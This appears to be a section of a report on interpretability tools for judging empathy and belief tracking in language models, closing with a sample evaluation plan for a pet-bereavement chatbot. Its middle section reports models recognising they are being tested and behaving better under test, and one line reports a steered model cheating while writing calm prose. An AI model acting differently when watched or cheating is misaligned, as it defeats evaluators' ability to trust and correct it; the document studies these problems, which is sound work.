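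Chulo and Joshi (2025), in *Decomposing Theory of Mind*, steered the small model Gemma-3-4B on BigToM, the benchmark that includes Noor's story. They derived the steering vector from 752 examples that paired a correct statement about a character's belief with an incorrect one. Steering raised accuracy on 1,000 false-belief questions from 32.5% to 46.7%, still slightly below the 50% expected from guessing between the two options.

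A similar gap can appear when the test is a model's report about itself. *All Quiet on the Neural Front* (2026) steered models with a direction for pain. The models didn't report pain when asked, although a classifier could detect the state at the point where the model formed its report. The paper had first checked that steering Llama-3.1-8B affected how it completed "I feel:". That check is weaker than it looks, because more than half of the completions with a matching word under the pain direction were lists of options such as "a) Guilty b) Happy".

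### Does steering reveal an ability or add one?

Li and colleagues added the same vectors to every story, so the vectors contained no information about whether a particular door was open. LLaVA's improvement at distinguishing the two versions under steering is therefore good evidence that the model already had that information.

However, LLaVA wasn't using the information, and the researchers supplied at least part of the missing connection by steering the model along directions they had found with 148 practice examples from the same benchmark, labelled with the right answers. Similarly, a student who solves a problem after a teacher points out which facts matter knew the facts and can do the sum, but choosing the relevant facts may have been the hard part. Steering revealed that LLaVA represented what the protagonist could see, but it also added some of the ability to answer from that representation,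 which a company deploying the model without steering would not get.

The Gemma result doesn't support even that much. Chulo and Joshi scored only false-belief stories, so steering may have made the model more likely to name the outdated location regardless of what the character had seen. It may also have made the answers more random, which would have moved the score up towards 50%, since Gemma had been choosing wrong answers about two-thirds of the time. Steering corrected 217 answers, but the net gain was 142, so it must also have made 75 correct answers wrong.

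Chulo and Joshi go further and conclude that emotional understanding underlies successful perspective-taking. They trained probes for 45 "cognitive actions" on short first-person stories written by Gemma itself. With steering, the probes for perceiving and valuing emotions responded in more layers, while those for questioning and for finding a single best solution responded in fewer. This shows that the probe responses and accuracy changed together. To show that the emotional changes caused the gain in accuracy, they would have to hold the emotional directions fixed during steering and see whether the gain disappeared.

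Steering with a vector from a different task would better test whether it reveals an ability. In Qwen2.5-14B, a direction from photograph stories shifted answers about beliefs as strongly as one from belief stories. If a photograph direction also improved a failing model's answers about both true and false beliefs, it would be hard to argue that the vector had supplied the answers to belief questions.

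### When the model recognises the test

Evaluation awareness is a language model's recognition that it is being tested, and it may change how the model behaves. This affects how to interpret the top row of the table, because a model that passes only when it recognises a test may fail with real users.

Developers and outside evaluators began to report the problem prominently in 2025. Apollo Research, an outside evaluator, couldn't rule out that evaluation awareness partly explained Claude Sonnet 4.5's low rates of deception, according to Fortune's *'I think you're testing me'* (2025). Anthropic then withheld full results from one set of tests of Claude Haiku 4.5, in which models have an opportunity to commit blackmail or worse. The model often said it was being tested, so Anthropic didn't trust the results to represent the model's behaviour in similar real situations, according to the system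 card passage quoted by Simon Willison (2025).

Results from 2026 are mixed. Apollo found that OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol mentioned being tested in 16% of samples, down from 43% for a version of GPT-5.5, according to the news site Forkast. Anthropic reported that Claude Sonnet 5 mentioned being tested significantly more often than earlier models, but that this had "only modest behavioral effects" so far. OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026) cautions that an absence of observed failures does not establish reliability, and that such an absence has to be read alongside the findings on evaluation awareness.

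A model may recognise a test without mentioning it in its reply. In *Evaluation Awareness in Language Models*, Heidari, Memarian and Rabusseau (2026) compared internal signs of test recognition with written ones in six open models. They built a mean-difference direction from 16 pairs of prompts, such as "You are talking to a real user" and "You are talking to an AI evaluator". In every model, this direction separated real conversations from benchmark questions with an AUROC above 0.7 at the best layer. Yet at least 93.9% of each model's replies showed no sign of awareness, and a prompt's score on the direction hardly predicted whether the reply would mention a test. The correlation never exceeded 0.19, and in four of the six models it was no higher than for random directions.

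A serious weakness of these probes is that their results depend on the wording of the prompts used to build them. In *A Probe Direction Is a Property of Its Prompt*, Noël (2026) wrote six ways of announcing a test and six ways of presenting a prompt as ordinary use, then built a direction from each of the 36 combinations. Across four Qwen models of different sizes, one combination suggested that larger models are more aware of being tested (a correlation of 0.94 with the logarithm of model size), and another suggested the reverse (−0.82). Differences between the models accounted for only 0.8% of the variation in scores. Directions that contained no information about evaluation also reproduced much of the published scores, because benchmark questions and real requests differ in surface features. Noël recommends using many wordings, since adding more test items barely helps. This advice also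 applies to empathy directions, which often come from a single pair of instructions.

### Activations in words

Newer tools describe activations in ordinary language. Anthropic's *Natural Language Autoencoders* (2026) introduced one that uses two further copies of a model. The first receives an activation and writes a few lines about it, and the second reads only those lines and tries to reconstruct the activation. Training rewards both for accurate reconstruction. With *h* for the original activation, *ĥ* for the reconstruction and *m* for the average activation, the usual score is

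1 − (average of ‖*h* − *ĥ*‖²) / (average of ‖*h* − *m*‖²)

A perfect reconstruction scores 1, and always guessing the average scores 0. The versions for three Claude models scored between about 0.6 and 0.8.

Anthropic used the tool to look for unspoken evaluation awareness. The descriptions indicated it in 16% of cases in a test of whether Claude would take destructive actions while programming and on 26% of problems in a popular coding benchmark. They indicated it in less than 1% of real conversations that users had agreed to share.

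Šekrst and Geld (2026), in *Natural Language Autoencoders Identify Without Explaining*, object that a description can be good enough to reconstruct an activation without being true, since even a wrong label works if the same activation always gets it. They accept that something inside Claude tracks the difference between tests and real use, because steering and more realistic prompts change the descriptions as expected. But a state that only registers artificial-looking prompts would respond the same way, so calling it a belief about being tested goes beyond the evidence. Anthropic also warns that the descriptions can be wrong, and looks for recurring themes in them instead of relying on single claims.

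Anthropic has also tried to correct for evaluation awareness. *Evaluation Awareness*, an online summary of part of the Mythos Preview system card, reports that internal measurements found awareness in about 29% of transcripts. When researchers suppressed the related directions, the model cooperated more with misuse, but deception and power-seeking changed little. Some of its good behaviour may therefore have depended on recognising the test. Alternatively, the directions may also carry general caution, which steering would have removed too. A weak steering effect isn't conclusive either. In *Evaluation Awareness Is Not One Capability* (2026), steering at a single layer hardly changed behaviour in three open models, even though probes could easily distinguish tests from real use. Internal analysis can thus help detect evaluation awareness, but it can't yet reliably estimate how a model would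 behave without it.

No systematic study seems to have used these tools to examine empathy or belief tracking yet. The closest example is in the September 2026 system card for Claude Fable 5.1 and Mythos 5.1. In a simulated conversation covering many months, a user became heavily dependent on the model. The model declined to make major decisions for the user and kept encouraging them to turn to a therapist and the people in their life. Anthropic reports that the descriptions of the model's activations included "a self-contained synthetic conversation being evaluated", although nobody had mentioned grading.

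That description was accurate, since the conversation was a test. It doesn't show that the good advice was insincere or that the model would have treated a real user worse. We also can't infer how common such descriptions are, because the activations came from an early version of the model and Anthropic applied the tool mostly to transcripts that its monitoring had flagged as concerning. Still, because a model may recognize a test, evaluators of emotional support should check whether it behaves the same way with people who aren't part of one.

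Researchers are also trying these tools on open models. *Evaluating and Improving Natural Language Autoencoders* (2026) tests whether descriptions of Qwen3-8B's activations reveal the native language of someone writing in English, a fact about the writer that the text doesn't state. Activation oracles, a related tool, answer questions about an activation. Evaluators could ask one what a user is feeling, but *When Activation Oracles Learn Not to Read* (2026) warns that a concept can be present in an activation and still missing from the oracle's answer. *On the Monitorability of Natural Language Autoencoders* (2026) reports a comparison in which answers based on an oracle and on an autoencoder shared only a minority of their concepts, even though both tools had read the same activation.

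### Who can look inside

Anyone with an internet connection can test a commercial chatbot, but internal analysis requires the model's weights (its parameters), which the developers of the leading closed models don't release. For this reason, Li and colleagues could examine the internals of only two models, though they also tested GPT-4o's answers. Outside researchers can study large open models, as Prakash and colleagues did, but most choose small ones that their computers can run.

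Evidence about the internals of leading models comes mostly from their developers, who choose what to examine and publish, and outsiders usually can't repeat the experiments. The developers' tools can also need a lot of computation. Anthropic's autoencoder generates hundreds of tokens for every activation, so running it on every token of a long conversation is impractical. Anthropic has released versions for several open models, so outsiders can at least study how reliable the method is.

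Output tests measure the product that people use, including any instructions the company has added. Their main weakness is that they can miss an internal state that does not show in the text. For example, when researchers steered Claude towards "desperate", it cheated while writing calm prose.

### An evaluation of an emotional-support model

Suppose a bereavement service wants to use an open model to talk with people whose pets have died. "Empathy" is too broad to test, so the service tests whether the model can recognise implied guilt and respond to it honestly, an ability that matters to its users. An honest response acknowledges the guilt without claiming to know whether an earlier call to the vet would have saved the animal. The table lists the steps of the evaluation and the claim each result would support.

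| Step | Result | Claim it would support |
|---|---|---|
| Test in conversation | The model addresses guilt far more often when the user feels it | It behaves competently with users like these |
| Check the instruments | Raters notice small differences planted in replies | If these raters later find no effect, any effect is probably smaller than that |
| Locate a signature | A probe detects implied guilt in situations it wasn't trained on | Implied guilt is decodable |
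| Compare a non-social task | The probe doesn't respond to similar reports about machines | The signature isn't just a record of delay followed by harm |
| Intervene | Swapping the signature changes whether the reply addresses guilt and little else | The signature influences the replies |
| Predict | Forecasts based on the signature beat those based on test scores | Looking inside improves predictions about new users |

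For the first step, bereaved owners who have agreed to take part talk to the model, with a counsellor available. Scored questions alone wouldn't be enough, since FACET found little relationship between recognising emotions and replying well. Afterwards, each owner says privately whether they had felt guilty, and raters who don't know the answer judge whether the model addressed guilt. The score is

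*D* = *P*(addresses guilt | user feels guilty) − *P*(addresses guilt | user doesn't)

If the model addresses guilt with 70% of guilty owners and 20% of the others, *D* is 0.5. A model that tells everyone not to blame themselves scores 0, however kind it sounds. To check for evaluation awareness, the service can later ask consenting ordinary users the same question. A much lower *D* among them would mean that the test had overstated the model's performance in ordinary use.

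Before trusting a low score, the service needs a positive control for its raters. It can give them 40 pairs of replies in which one reply responds to the implied guilt slightly more specifically than the other. A rater who guessed would get 26 or more pairs right about 4% of the time. Raters who score below 26 need more training, or the differences between replies need to be larger.

To find a signature, researchers can train a probe on pairs of messages such as "I noticed he was ill at nine and rang the vet straight away" and "I noticed he was ill at seven and rang the vet at nine". They should use many wordings, for the reasons Noël gives, and compare the probe with a classifier that sees only the text. *From Encoding to Generation* (2026) shows how the next stage could work. It looks for patterns for ten emotions in a small Llama model, using 400 descriptions of situations for each emotion,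 then tracks those patterns while the model replies to other messages. Some of the descriptions name the feeling ("I was scared when I saw a mountain lion"), which a test of implied guilt would have to avoid. The probe should also work on messages from people who missed a friend's last phone call or left a gate open. If it doesn't, it may have learned only to recognise details of the vet examples.

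The matched non-social task keeps the story's structure but removes the person. In one version, a pump's alarm sounds at seven, an automatic controller shuts the pump down at nine, and the motor burns out. In the other, the controller reacts at once and the motor burns out anyway. If the probe separates these two reports as well as it separates the owners' messages, it is probably detecting a delay before something bad happens. The model might still use that information to console people, but it would be wrong to label it "guilt".

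The researchers then swap the signature from the "seven" message into the model's run on the "nine" message. If they have identified it correctly, the reply should address guilt that nothing in the message suggests, while still mentioning the dog and answering any practical questions. Removing the signature from the run on the "seven" message should have the opposite effect, and swaps along random directions should have neither. The researchers can also trace how the signature affects the reply. Sahin and colleagues did this for beliefs by altering the out-of-date signal, then copying only the retrieval heads' resulting queries into an otherwise unaltered run. The model's preference shifted in the same direction as under the full alteration, but by less, so the queries carried part of the effect.

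In the last step, the researchers choose users whose guilt doesn't match how long they delayed, such as an owner who waited two hours but blames the vet, and another who rang immediately but blames herself. They record in advance which users they expect the model to misread, basing one set of predictions on the probe's readings and another on the earlier test scores alone. If the predictions based on the probe are clearly more accurate, the service can use it to pass difficult conversations to a counsellor. Otherwise, the service can rely on output tests, which are cheaper and would also work on a closed model.
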